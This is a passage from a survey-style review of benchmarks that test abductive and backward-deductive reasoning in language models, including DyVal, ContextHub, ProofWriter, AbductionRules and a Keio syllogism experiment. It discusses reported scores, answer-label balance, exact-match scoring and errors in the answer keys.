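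*Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses ContextHub and defines its three labels entirely by entailment. A statement is True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and N/A otherwise. The same definitions cover the abductive problems.

Backward deduction is still useful for abduction. People use it to rule out rain when they see a clear sky, and a model that gets it wrong will keep hypotheses that the evidence has refuted. The N/A cases also test whether a model avoids treating a plausible cause as a proven one. But a high score is not evidence that a model can think of a good explanation or choose one.

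### GPT-4's results on DyVal

Zhu and colleagues generated 500 problems for each test set and repeated each test three times with new problems. They used four levels of difficulty, D1 to D4, and tested eight models, of which four scored about zero on everything. The strongest was the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, followed by GPT-3.5. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the first three levels, with the rules listed from the leaves up to the root:

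| Level | Depth and width | Rules between root and leaf | GPT-4, deductive | GPT-4, abductive | GPT-3.5, deductive | GPT-3.5, abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 37.9 |
| D2 | 3, 2 | 2 | 98.5 | 78.8 | 64.6 | 53.5 |
| D3 | 3, 3 | 2 | 98.2 | 64.7 | 63.5 | 56.1 |

GPT-4 hardly declined on deduction, but it lost almost 29 points on the abductive problems between D1 and D3. The drop from D2 to D3 is notable because the trees got wider but not deeper, with more statements in each rule and more rules irrelevant to the answer.

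Zhu and colleagues conclude that models perform much worse on abductive logic than on deductive logic. In support, they cite the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The conclusion fits GPT-4 well but not every model. GPT-3.5's gap between deductive and abductive scores shrank from 44 points at D1 to 7 at D3. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, scored 56.4 per cent on abductive problems at D1 and 11.9 per cent on deductive ones.

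The scores are also hard to judge without knowing how often N/A was the right answer. A leaf's value can be determined only if the root is false and every rule on the path down to the leaf uses OR, except that the rule directly above the leaf may use NOT. An AND anywhere on the path leaves the parts of the antecedent undetermined. A NOT higher up makes the statement below it true, and a true consequent doesn't determine whether its antecedent is true. Longer paths therefore produce more N/A answers.

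If the program picks the three operations equally often, picks the root's value by a coin toss and does not balance the labels afterwards, N/A is the right answer for two thirds of the problems at D1 and roughly nine in ten at D2. If the root is instead always false, as it is in every problem with several rules that Zhu and colleagues print, the share is one third at D1 and about four fifths at D2. In either case, GPT-4 did at best about as well at D2 as a program that always answered N/A. The actual test sets may have had a different mix of labels, and Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this task, not accuracy by label.

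A growing share of N/A answers would also explain why GPT-3.5's scores in the table rose as the abductive problems got harder, since a model that often answers N/A would improve without reasoning any better. Zhu and colleagues noticed something similar on another of their tasks, where the score of Meta's Llama 2 13B rose with difficulty even though the model was essentially guessing.

### The order of the rules

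The order in which a problem lists its rules makes no difference to the logic. Zhu and colleagues tried three orders: from the leaves to the root, from the root to the leaves, and random. These are the results on abductive problems, again in per cent:

| Model and level | Leaves first | Root first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, D1 | 93.5 | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4, D2 | 78.8 | 48.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4, D3 | 64.7 | 49.8 | 58.5 |
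| GPT-3.5, D1 | 37.9 | 49.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-3.5, D2 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5, D3 | 56.1 | 60.8 | 57.9 |

GPT-4's abductive score fell by 30 points at D2 when the rules came root first, even though a solver has to start at the root and work down. GPT-3.5 gained a few points from the same order. GPT-4's deductive scores also fell with the root first, but by less, from 98.5 to 92.5 per cent at D2.

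The effect of rule order is as large as the gap between deduction and abduction that the experiment was meant to measure. GPT-4's deductive score at D2 was 20 points above its abductive score when the rules were in leaves-first order, and 44 points above it when the root came first. A single figure for how much harder abduction is would depend heavily on the order chosen.

### Mistakes, prompts and people

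Zhu and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4's failures on each of four tasks, including abductive logic. One common mistake was treating a false OR like a false AND. If "A or B" is false, both A and B are false, but GPT-4 sometimes concluded only that one or the other *might* be false.

The paper's three printed examples of abductive failure show how the N/A label can hide such a mistake. In one, the last rule is "(aad or aak) → aan" and aan is false, so aad and aak are both false. GPT-4 wrote that either aad or aak must be false, found nothing that determined the value of aab, and answered N/A. Because aad is false, the rule "(not aac) → aad" makes aac true, which leaves aab undetermined. GPT-4 therefore reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, as it did in another of the three examples.

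In the remaining example, GPT-4 answered N/A without any reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues also print N/A as the correct answer. By their own rule, the answer should be False, because the root aao is false and three OR rules in a row connect it to the leaf in question, which makes every statement on the path false. The printed answer is probably a mistake, since otherwise this would not have been a failure.

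GPT-3.5's accuracy varied widely with the prompt. On abductive problems at D4, the hardest level, it got 54.3 per cent right with the ordinary prompt, 43.7 per cent when asked to reason step by step, and 41.6 per cent when shown three solved examples. With skills-in-context prompting, which demonstrates basic skills and ways of combining them, it got 78.3 per cent right, compared with 63.0 per cent on deductive problems.

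Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on generated abductive and graph problems, using 100 samples of each kind from levels D1 to D3. Its accuracy on D4 abductive problems rose from 55.3 to 85.1 per cent. So little training probably would not have been enough if GPT-3.5 had lacked some basic capacity for backward reasoning. But the improvement may come partly from learning which label is most common, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

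To compare the models with people, Zhu and colleagues had 82 participants with at least a bachelor's degree each solve five D4 problems from every mathematical and logical task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than the average participant on most tasks, but Zhu and colleagues single out abductive logic and linear equations as weak areas for GPT-4. They suggest that the generated problems may be harder for people than for models, and note that their participants may not represent the best human performance. People might do much better on the same problems written in words, since long lists of rules about "aaf" and "aag" are tedious to keep track of.

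### ContextHub: the same logic in everyday words

ContextHub allows that comparison for models. Hua and colleagues took DyVal templates at four levels of difficulty, with depths from 2 to 5, and filled in each one with random letter strings and with content from eleven of Wikipedia's subject areas, such as health, religion and mathematics. Each template has five versions in letters and five in each subject area. Claude 3 Opus wrote the subject-area versions.

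Hua and colleagues give the total as 18,240 items, but the figures behind it do not quite agree. The easiest level has 360 abductive and 600 deductive items, and in the 2024 version each of the six harder sets has 2,880, which adds up to 18,240. However, the harder sets are supposed to have 40 templates each, with 60 versions of each template, which would make 2,400 items per set and 15,360 in total.

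In one of the simplest everyday problems, the rule is that land that has undergone significant uplift or powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains. The land in question has no such mountains, and the task is to decide whether powerful erosion has shaped it. By the rule, the answer is False. But a reader who knows some geology will see that the rule is wrong, since erosion also wears mountains down, and may answer that nobody can tell. The letter version of the problem, "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz", avoids this difficulty because the letters have no meaning that could conflict with the rule.

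Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and 01.AI. They found that most of them did better on deductive than on abductive problems, and that this held in most subject areas. They show the abductive results as charts, and the scores they print as numbers are for deduction. In these, the wording mattered at least as much as the difficulty:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average F1 of 100, 98.5, 91.7 and 83.5 on the letter versions of the four levels. On the everyday versions of the hardest level, it scored between 39.8 and 52.9, depending on the subject.
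- The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, did better with words at the second level. It scored 51.8 on letters and between 66.4 and 77.1 on everyday subjects.

Large models tended to do better with letters, while small ones often relied on the content. This makes the finding about deduction and abduction harder to interpret, because errors on everyday problems can come from the translation as well as the reasoning.

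Hua and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus screen the translations, and five annotators with doctorates reviewed samples over four rounds. In a final sample of 220 questions per level, every question at the three easier levels matched its template, as did 96.4 per cent at the hardest. Between 93 and 96 per cent passed a further check that the question did not depend on known facts.

### What GPT-4o got wrong

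Hua and colleagues also sorted 970 of GPT-4o's errors from the two easiest levels into four groups:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Shallow thinking, such as answering N/A without using all the information | 37.11% |
| Weak grasp of the contrapositive ("if P then Q" implies "if not Q then not P") | 25.48% |
| Failure on "counterfactual" questions, where prior knowledge overrides the rule | 24.94% |
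| Inconsistent use of simple expressions such as "A or B" | 12.47% |

Backward deduction relies mainly on the contrapositive, which none of the deductive problems requires, so about a quarter of these errors probably came from the abductive half. The table does not show how often GPT-4o failed at each kind of reasoning, because the percentages combine both kinds of problem and Hua and colleagues selected the errors by hand.

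Hua and colleagues' example of a "counterfactual" question is mistaken. The rule is that global temperatures will rise if climate change is warming the oceans or if people are releasing greenhouse gases in large quantities. The model is also given that "global temperatures are not rising" is false. The question is whether people are releasing greenhouse gases in large quantities. Hua and colleagues give the correct answer as False and say that a model that answers True has let its knowledge of the world override the logic.

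But if "temperatures are not rising" is false, temperatures *are* rising. The consequent is then true, so the answer under the benchmark's rule is N/A. False would be correct if the model had been told that temperatures are not rising, so the question seems to contain one negation too many. At least four other items from the same template in the public dataset have this defect, including one about whether a theorem can be proved. A model that reasoned correctly about any of them would answer N/A and be marked wrong.

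The answer True is wrong as a deduction, since warming oceans could be the reason instead. But it is the answer closest to abduction in Peirce's sense. Temperatures are rising and emissions would explain that, so there is reason to suspect emissions. The model's answer is a reasonable hypothesis stated with too much confidence.

### Later work on the same templates

Researchers have continued to use ContextHub as a general test of propositional logic. Lei and colleagues tried to correct how Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, handles one reasoning pattern without affecting others. They treated each template as a pattern, trained the model on one version, and checked whether it then solved the other versions.

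Before any correction, the model answered 60.7 per cent of the questions correctly at the easiest level, 53.2 per cent at the second and 45.1 per cent at the third. These figures combine deductive and abductive problems. If the easiest level had ContextHub's full mix of ten deductive and six abductive templates, always answering N/A would have been right for 9 of the 16, or 56 per cent, not far below the model's score.

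The best version of their method raised the three scores to 74.1, 64.8 and 55.0 per cent. It first adjusts the model so that different patterns depend on more separate parts of the network, then trains it on the corrected example. Lei and colleagues also found that models scored about 10 points lower on the logical questions than on questions that only required repeating a premise. That comparison separates reading from reasoning, which the DyVal results could not do, but it does not separate forward from backward inference.

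## ProofWriter, AbductionRules and UniADILR: supplying the missing fact

In a missing-fact problem, a model receives some facts and rules in English and a statement that they do not prove. It has to name a fact that would make the statement provable. This is abduction in the formal sense, with the facts and rules as the theory T, the statement as the observation M, and the missing fact as the hypothesis. DyVal and ContextHub use backward deduction instead.

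### A small theory with two missing facts

The best-known version of the task comes from Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, who work at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. One of their theories, slightly reworded, has four facts and four rules:

- Erin is young. Charlie is big. Charlie is blue. Dave is white.
- Anyone blue is kind.
- Anyone kind is young.
- Anyone young and not kind is big.
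- Anyone big and young is quiet.

The theory proves that Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue, so Charlie is kind, and therefore young. Since Charlie is also big, the last rule applies.

It does not prove that Erin is quiet, because it gives Erin's age but not Erin's size. Two different facts would each fill the gap:

1. "Erin is big" satisfies the last rule directly, since Erin is already young.
2. "Erin is not kind" works in two steps. Erin is young and not kind, so Erin is big, and the last rule then applies.

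A complete answer lists both. Other statements have one missing fact or none:

| Statement | Single facts that would make it provable |
|---|---|
| Dave is kind | Dave is blue |
| Erin is quiet | Erin is big; Erin is not kind |
| Dave is quiet | None |

Dave would have to be both big and young, and no single fact gives Dave both properties. The pair "Dave is big" and "Dave is young" would be an explanation under the general definition, but Tafjord and colleagues limit the answer to one fact, so the correct reply is "None". They also exclude the statement itself, since adding "Erin is quiet" would trivially prove "Erin is quiet". With these limits, every correct answer is a minimal explanation, because the theory neither proves nor disproves the statement until the fact is added. The limits also keep the search short, because a program only has to test one fact at a time.

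The task only works if facts that the theory neither proves nor disproves count as unknown. Some logic systems instead treat every unprovable fact as false (the closed-world assumption). Under that assumption, Erin is not kind, because nothing proves that Erin is, and the theory therefore already proves that Erin is big and quiet. Tafjord and colleagues therefore built their abductive problems only from theories that use the open-world assumption, under which a statement can be true, false or unknown.

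The Allen Institute for AI (2020) describes this part of the data as abductive reasoning "to make uncertain statements certain". The statement becomes certain only if the added fact is true, and the theory gives no reason to think that it is, or that Erin is big rather than unkind. The task tests whether a model can generate explanations, but not whether it can tell a likely explanation from an unlikely one.

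### How ProofWriter's data and model worked

Tafjord and colleagues started from RuleTaker, an earlier collection of artificial theories for testing deduction. A program had generated each theory in a formal language and then turned it into English with templates. The formal versions were small enough for the researchers to list every possible fact and statement and test each pair with a theorem prover. If adding the fact to the theory made the statement provable, they included the fact in the statement's list of answers. These lists are complete, which is rare in tests of abduction.

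They then trained T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, to write out the whole list for a given theory and statement. The training theories came from D3, a set whose original questions need up to three steps of reasoning. They tested the model on new problems from D3 and from D5, whose original questions need up to five steps. F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct list, while "perfect match" accuracy counts only lists that are exactly right. T5-11B reached an F1 of 97.4 and an accuracy of 94.5 per cent on D3, and 97.3 and 93.5 per cent on D5. About three in ten of the test problems had the answer "None".

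The model found missing facts less reliably when the proof that they completed was longer:

| Steps in the completed proof | Listed facts found, D3 | Listed facts found, D5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 36.8% | 78.1% |

The lowest figure comes from only 19 facts, but the decline is steady in both sets. Most proofs in the data are short, so the overall scores mostly reflect easy cases.

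Performance also fell on theories written by people. T5-11B made no mistakes on simple theories about birds, but its accuracy was 62 per cent on one theory about electrical circuits. The bird and circuit problems average only 0.24 missing facts each, so a program that always answered "None" would be right on at least 76 per cent of them, although the share may differ for the circuit theory above. Tafjord and colleagues concluded that the task was only partly solved.

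### AbductionRules and the patterns in its data

*AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022) framed the task in a more Peircean way. The model receives rules, facts and an *unexpected* observation, and writes the fact that would explain the observation. The data are split into an animal group and a people group. *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023), a survey of logical reasoning datasets, lists 23,100 training and 6,600 test problems for the animal group and 4,864 test problems for the people group.

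Young and colleagues trained existing language models on these data and found that the models learned abductive techniques that carried over to other problems, but also learned to exploit the structure of the data. Any program that generates thousands of problems from a few templates creates this risk. Suppose every observation matches the consequent of one rule with three conditions, and the facts always supply two of those conditions. A model could then find the rule whose consequent resembles the observation and copy the condition the facts lack. This method would be correct on every problem of this form, but it would fail on "Erin is quiet", which has a second answer one rule further back, and on "Dave is quiet", which has no answer.

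### Explaining a family relation in words and in symbols

A model can also look for an explanation among facts it already has. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 family trees with 26 people and rules such as "if x is the sister of y and y is the mother of z, then x is the aunt of z". Given an observation such as "Lisa is Bob's aunt", the model had to pick one rule and the facts that produce the observation, in this case that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched one of the reference proofs.

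Tang and colleagues call this abduction, although the prompt contains both facts and the rule needed to prove the observation. If the prompt is true, so is the explanation. The model has to search backward from the observation to find the proof, but it doesn't have to guess a missing fact.

They ran every problem in two versions. One kept ordinary words for the relations. The other replaced them with arbitrary symbols, so that "parent", for instance, became "r1". These are the shares of explanations that were exactly right, in per cent:

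| Model and prompt | Ordinary words | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, direct answer | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT, asked to think step by step | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| ChatGPT, shown worked examples | 21.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to think step by step | 33.4 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4, shown worked examples | 69.2 | 44.2 |

The change of wording lowered GPT-4's score by 25 points when it had worked examples, but by only about two points otherwise. Tang and colleagues suspected that the long prompts in the main experiment were hiding some of the effect. In a further experiment with smaller family trees, scores were again higher on the version in words.

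Tang and colleagues think models rely more on what words mean than on the rules they are given. GPT-4 has learned that a mother's sister is an aunt, so it can find the right facts without using the rule. A deductive version of the experiment supports this: GPT-4 judged 90.4 per cent of family statements correctly without the rules and 90.0 per cent with them. A separate test used ProofWriter's theories, which contain statements that can't be judged from experience, such as "the cow likes the squirrel". There, ChatGPT's direct answers to one-step deductive problems were equally accurate with words and with symbols, at about 69 per cent.

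However, the two versions of the family problems differ in format as well as vocabulary. Tang and colleagues tried both English sentences and logical notation for each version and reported whichever worked better, which was English for the version with words and logical notation for the version with symbols. The 25-point gap therefore reflects both differences. Because each version was given its better format, awkward notation probably doesn't explain the gap, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of meaning either.

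Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, had the same worry about content and also suspected that training data might overlap with popular benchmarks. So they built NeuLR, a dataset of 3,000 problems with neutral content, divided among deduction, induction and abduction. In the abductive problems, the model again must supply a single missing fact.

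### UniADILR

UniADILR, published by Yu Sheng and colleagues in 2025, combines abductive, deductive and inductive problems in one dataset to test whether a model that has learned one kind of inference does better at the others. The dataset has two parts, PSy and HGc, and each contains all three kinds of problem. Sheng and colleagues tested models ranging from a 780-million-parameter version of T5 to GPT-4.

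According to *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains on the abductive problems of the HGc part, each problem mixes relevant premises with distractors, and the model has to select the right ones. This makes the task closer to Tang and colleagues' than to ProofWriter's, because the problem already contains the material for the answer. The model writes out its answer instead of picking a numbered option, but a high score is still only weak evidence that it can think of a premise the problem doesn't state, as with a multiple-choice test.

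### What current models score, and what exact match hides

In the spring of 2026, Salimi and colleagues ran eleven models on ProofWriter, AbductionRules and NeuLR for their survey. Each prompt told the model to give only the answer, with no explanation. The scores of five of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | ProofWriter, exact list | ProofWriter, F1 | AbductionRules, exact fact | NeuLR, exact fact |
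|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.7 | 35.9 | 89.2 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2 | 34.1 | 92.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 34.5 | 95.2 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 99.6 | 70.8 |

AbductionRules no longer separates the strongest models, while ProofWriter still looks very hard. GPT-5.4 scored 21.5 per cent on ProofWriter and T5-11B scored 93.5 per cent in 2020, but this does not mean that GPT-5.4 reasons worse. T5-11B had trained on thousands of problems from the same generator and had learned the exact form of the answer. The survey also took 80 problems from each proof length from one to five, while in the original D5 test almost 60 per cent of the listed facts complete a one-step proof and about 1 per cent complete a five-step proof.

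The exact-match rule is probably the main reason for the low scores. Suppose a model is asked what would make "Erin is quiet" provable and answers only "Erin is big". That fact is correct, but the reference list also contains "Erin is not kind", so exact match gives 0, the same score as for a wrong answer such as "Erin is purple". F1 gives partial credit. With one correct fact, no wrong facts and one missing fact, it is 2 / (2 + 0 + 1), or about 0.67. This is why GPT-5.4's F1 is almost three times its accuracy.

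Longer proofs make the rule harsher because they tend to have longer lists of missing facts. If the theory did not say that Charlie is blue, "Charlie is quiet" would have three missing facts. "Charlie is young" would complete a one-step proof, "Charlie is kind" a two-step proof and "Charlie is blue" a three-step proof. A model has to name all three to score a point. In the D5 test, problems with at least one answer have about 1.6 listed facts on average.

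A different problem arises when the reference has only one fact, as in AbductionRules and NeuLR. In the same example, if the reference were "Charlie is blue", exact match would mark "Charlie is young" wrong even though it also makes the statement provable. ProofWriter avoids this because a theorem prover found every valid fact in advance, so the only valid answers missing from the list are rewordings such as "Erin isn't kind". The number of correct answers marked wrong in AbductionRules and NeuLR depends on how often their generators produce problems with a second valid fact. GPT-5.4's score of 99.6 per cent on AbductionRules suggests that this is rare there, at least in the 250 problems the survey used.

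Word-overlap scores do not show whether a model's fact proves the conclusion, because they compare wording and not logic. "Charlie is young" and "Charlie is purple" each share two of their three words with "Charlie is blue", but "Charlie is purple" proves nothing. Qwen2.5 3B scored 73.6 on word overlap in AbductionRules while getting 20 per cent of the facts right. A better check would add the model's fact to the theory and run a theorem prover, as Tafjord and colleagues did to build their lists of missing facts.

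The most recent scores come from Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, a collection of 27 datasets. They left out datasets that current models have saturated, and AbductionRules is not in the collection. They gave eight language models 50 problems each from ProofWriter, UniADILR and NeuLR, and asked for three direct answers to every problem and three answers with a chain of thought. They scored ProofWriter and UniADILR by exact match. For NeuLR, an LLM judge compared each answer with the reference. The table gives the results in per cent, with the direct answer before the arrow and the chain of thought after it:

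| Model | ProofWriter | UniADILR (HGc) | NeuLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 37.3 → 40.0 | 42.7 → 33.3 | 58.7 → 64.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 40.0 → 44.0 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 68.7 → 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 42.0 → 47.3 | 64.0 → 46.7 | 54.0 → 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 34.0 → 59.3 | 14.0 → 14.3 | 52.7 → 66.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.3 → 17.3 | 40.0 → 2.7 | 30.0 → 64.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 15.3 → 52.7 | 9.3 → 4.0 | 28.0 → 62.0 |
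| Qwen-3.5-4B | 16.0 → 52.0 | 13.3 → 8.0 | 13.3 → 68.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 7.3 → 8.7 | 0.7 → 3.3 | 3.3 → 37.3 |

The ProofWriter scores are higher than in the survey, but the two studies used different models, samples and prompts, so the difference does not measure progress. The highest ProofWriter score, 59.3 per cent for Qwen-3.5-27B, is the least reliable in its column. It varied by 23 points between the three rounds, and the scores exclude the many chains of thought that the Qwen models left unfinished.

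A chain of thought helped most models on ProofWriter and nearly all on NeuLR, where the smallest models gained the most. Both tasks can take several steps, where written reasoning usually helps. But on UniADILR, a chain of thought lowered the scores of five of the eight models, with Gemma-4-E4B dropping from 60 correct answers out of 150 to 4.

In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues read this as a sign that a chain of thought often hurts open-ended hypothesis generation. That does not fit UniADILR well, because they describe its hypotheses as constrained and its answers as formally checkable. Gemma-4-E4B may instead have reasoned acceptably but, after a long chain of thought, worded its final answer differently or included one premise too many. Exact match gives either answer 0. The same model more than doubled its score on NeuLR, where a judge could overlook differences in wording. Rescoring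 the UniADILR answers with a program that checks whether the chosen premises support the conclusion would show how many of the 56 lost answers were mistakes in reasoning.

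## The Keio syllogism experiment: the same sentences as deduction and as abduction

Tests of deduction and abduction usually differ in wording and answer format as well as in the direction of inference, so their scores are hard to compare. Abe, Ando and colleagues at Keio University in Tokyo removed most of these differences in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave four models the same pairs of sentences in two tasks. In the deduction task, the models had to decide what follows from both sentences, and in the abduction task, what would explain one of them.

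### Turning a syllogism round

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Abe and colleagues build their abductions as Peirce did, by exchanging the minor premise and the conclusion of a valid syllogism:

- **Deduction:** All things that were in the bag are white. These balls were in the bag. Therefore, these balls are white.
- **Abduction:** All things that were in the bag are white. These balls are white. Hypothesis: these balls were in the bag.

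The abduction affirms the consequent, so a model asked what follows deductively from the rule and the white balls should answer that nothing follows about the bag.

Abe and colleagues vary the pair in three ways. The rule can say "all" or "no", it can run from the bag to whiteness or from whiteness to the bag, and the balls can be white or not white. This gives eight patterns:

| Rule | The balls are | What follows about the balls? | What would explain their color? |
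|---|---|---|---|
| All things in the bag are white | white | neither | they were in the bag |
| All white things are in the bag | white | they were in the bag | neither |
| All things in the bag are white | not white | they were not in the bag | neither |
| All white things are in the bag | not white | neither | they were not in the bag |
| No things in the bag are white | white | they were not in the bag | neither |
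| No white things are in the bag | white | they were not in the bag | neither |
| No things in the bag are white | not white | neither | they were in the bag |
| No white things are in the bag | not white | neither | they were in the bag |

"Neither" means that neither "they were in the bag" nor "they were not in the bag" is right. Every row has exactly one "neither" because each rule connects the balls' color with the bag in only one direction. If the rule goes from the observed color to a statement about the bag, that statement follows from the color but doesn't explain it. If the rule goes the other way, the statement explains the color but doesn't follow from it.

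By contraposition, "All white things are in the bag" also means that anything outside the bag is not white. Being outside the bag would therefore explain why the balls are not white, but we can't deduce that they are outside, because they could be red balls inside it.

The third row is backward deduction. Everything in the bag is white and these balls are not, so they certainly were not in the bag. But being outside the bag doesn't make a ball any particular color, so the right answer to the abduction question is "neither". In an abductive problem from DyVal or ContextHub, the right answer would be that the balls were not in the bag. The answers also differ in the first row, where "they were in the bag" is correct in the Keio experiment but N/A would be correct in DyVal or ContextHub.

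A model that reasoned perfectly but treated every abduction problem as a deduction would therefore get none of them right.

The "neither" labels depend on the strict definition of an explanation, which requires the hypothesis to entail the observation. If all white things are in the bag, half of all balls are in the bag and a fifth of all balls are white, then learning that a ball is in the bag raises the probability that it is white from 20 to 40 per cent. Someone with a looser definition might accept that the ball's being in the bag partially explains why it is white. The prompt guards against this reading by stating that the observation follows logically from the rule and the hypothesis.

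### The design

Abe and colleagues wrote 27 triples of terms by hand, each with a subject, a property people can observe and one they can't observe directly, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag". They put each triple into all eight patterns, which gave 216 problems per task.

The model chooses among three numbered options: the statement, its negation, and "neither". "Neither" is right in half of the problems in each task. Among the remaining abduction problems, the right answer is affirmative in 81 and negative in 27, and these counts are reversed for deduction.

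The options remove the scoring problems of ProofWriter and UniADILR, because a model can't lose marks for unusual wording. They also remove most of the search, since a reasoner only has to check whether the statement or its negation would produce the observation. Abe and colleagues call the task a simpler version of hypothesis generation, but the model only chooses from the given options. At most one option in each problem is an explanation, so the model never has to judge which of two explanations is better.

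They ran each task both without examples and with eight solved examples, one per pattern, all about shoes, a shop and waterproofing. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models date from 2023 and 2024 because Abe and colleagues presented *Abductive reasoning with syllogistic forms in large language models* at a conference in September 2024, though they didn't post it until March 2026.

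They also limited each answer to ten tokens (words or word fragments) to prevent redundant text, which left room for an option number but not for a chain of thought.

### Scores, and the 50 per cent that "neither" would earn

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on all problems and then on those where "neither" was right:

| Model | Solved examples | Abduction, all | Abduction, "neither" | Deduction, all | Deduction, "neither" |
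|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 31.0 | 0.9 | 33.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | eight | 29.6 | 1.9 | 46.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | none | 41.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | eight | 28.7 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 37.5 | 12.0 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | eight | 28.7 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | none | 37.0 | 0.9 | 53.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | eight | 75.5 | 63.0 | 84.7 | 86.1 |

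Every model did better on deduction than on abduction, with and without examples. GPT-4 had the largest gap. The examples brought it close to a perfect score on deduction but lowered its abduction score by 13 points.

GPT-4 got 90 of the 216 abduction problems right, or 41.7 per cent, which Abe and colleagues describe as slightly above chance. Picking one of the three options at random would get about 72 right, but always answering "neither" would get 108, or 50 per cent. Seven of the eight abduction scores and four of the eight deduction scores are below 50 per cent. The only abduction score above it is Llama-3-70B's with examples.

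The average also obscures how uneven GPT-4's performance was. The model correctly answered 90 of the 108 problems that have an explanation, or 83 per cent, but never recognized that the other 108 have none.

### What the models did instead of answering "neither"

To check whether GPT-4 was solving the abduction problems as deductions, Abe and colleagues marked its answers against the deduction key. Its score rose from 41.7 to 51.9 per cent. On the 108 problems where the correct abductive answer was "neither", it gave the valid deductive conclusion 103 times. On the other 108, where strict deduction would always give "neither", it gave that answer nine times. Abe and colleagues conclude that deduction influenced GPT-4's answers but that the model did not simply mistake one task for the other.

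These counts suggest a simpler description, in which a model reads every rule as running both ways, so that "all things in the bag are white" also means that all white things are in the bag. Such a model would always find a connection between color and bag, so it would never answer "neither". It would give the explanation in the 108 problems that have one and the deductive conclusion in the rest. GPT-4's answers match this pattern in 90 + 103 = 193 of the 216 problems, or 89 per cent. Reading a rule both ways amounts to the conversational reading of "if" as "if and only if", under which the same statement both follows from the observation and explains it.

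Abe and colleagues also consider the *atmosphere effect*, a tendency to choose a negative conclusion because a premise contains a negation. When the rule or the observation contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 chose the negative option in 68 per cent of abduction problems, although that option was correct in only 17 per cent. In deduction, it chose the negative option in 71 per cent of such problems, and that option was correct in 50 per cent.

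Because of the experiment's design, this habit lowers accuracy less in deduction than in abduction. A program that answered "not in the bag" whenever it saw a negation, and "in the bag" otherwise, would get four of the eight deductive patterns right but only two of the eight abductive ones, scoring 50 and 25 per cent without any reasoning. With examples, Llama-3-8B scored 49.5 and 28.7 per cent, and GPT-3.5 scored 46.3 and 29.6. Llama-3-8B got 107 of the 108 deductions with a definite conclusion right and none of the 108 without one, which is almost exactly what the program would do. For these two models, the gap between the tasks is weak evidence that abduction is harder.

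The smaller models' failure on "neither" isn't specific to abduction either. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi) lists a reluctance to answer that no conclusion follows among the biases that earlier research found in deductive syllogisms. GPT-4 with examples, however, recognized 94 per cent of the deduction problems without a conclusion but only 3 per cent of the abduction problems without an explanation.

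Abe and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that training data may contain fewer abduction problems than deduction problems, and that models may not be able to apply the abduction found in ordinary text to syllogisms. They did test whether the word "hypothesis" misled the models, since a common type of language-understanding test uses it for a statement that may follow from a premise. Replacing it with "reason" made little difference. The models also did not often choose answers that contradicted the rule or the observation.

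None of this explains why GPT-4 did worse with the examples. Its accuracy on the only abductive pattern with a negative answer fell from 25 of 27 to 6. The examples may have pushed it toward strict deduction, under which the answer to that pattern is "neither", but the re-marking can't test this because it covered only answers given without examples. Llama-3-70B doubled its score with eight examples, so the task was learnable from them.

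### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. Abe and colleagues labeled 66 abduction problems "consistent" because common sense supports the rule, 66 "inconsistent" because common sense contradicts it, and 84 "neutral". For example, the rule "everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy" is inconsistent. The labels are based on how believable the rule is, whereas psychologists usually vary how believable the conclusion is.

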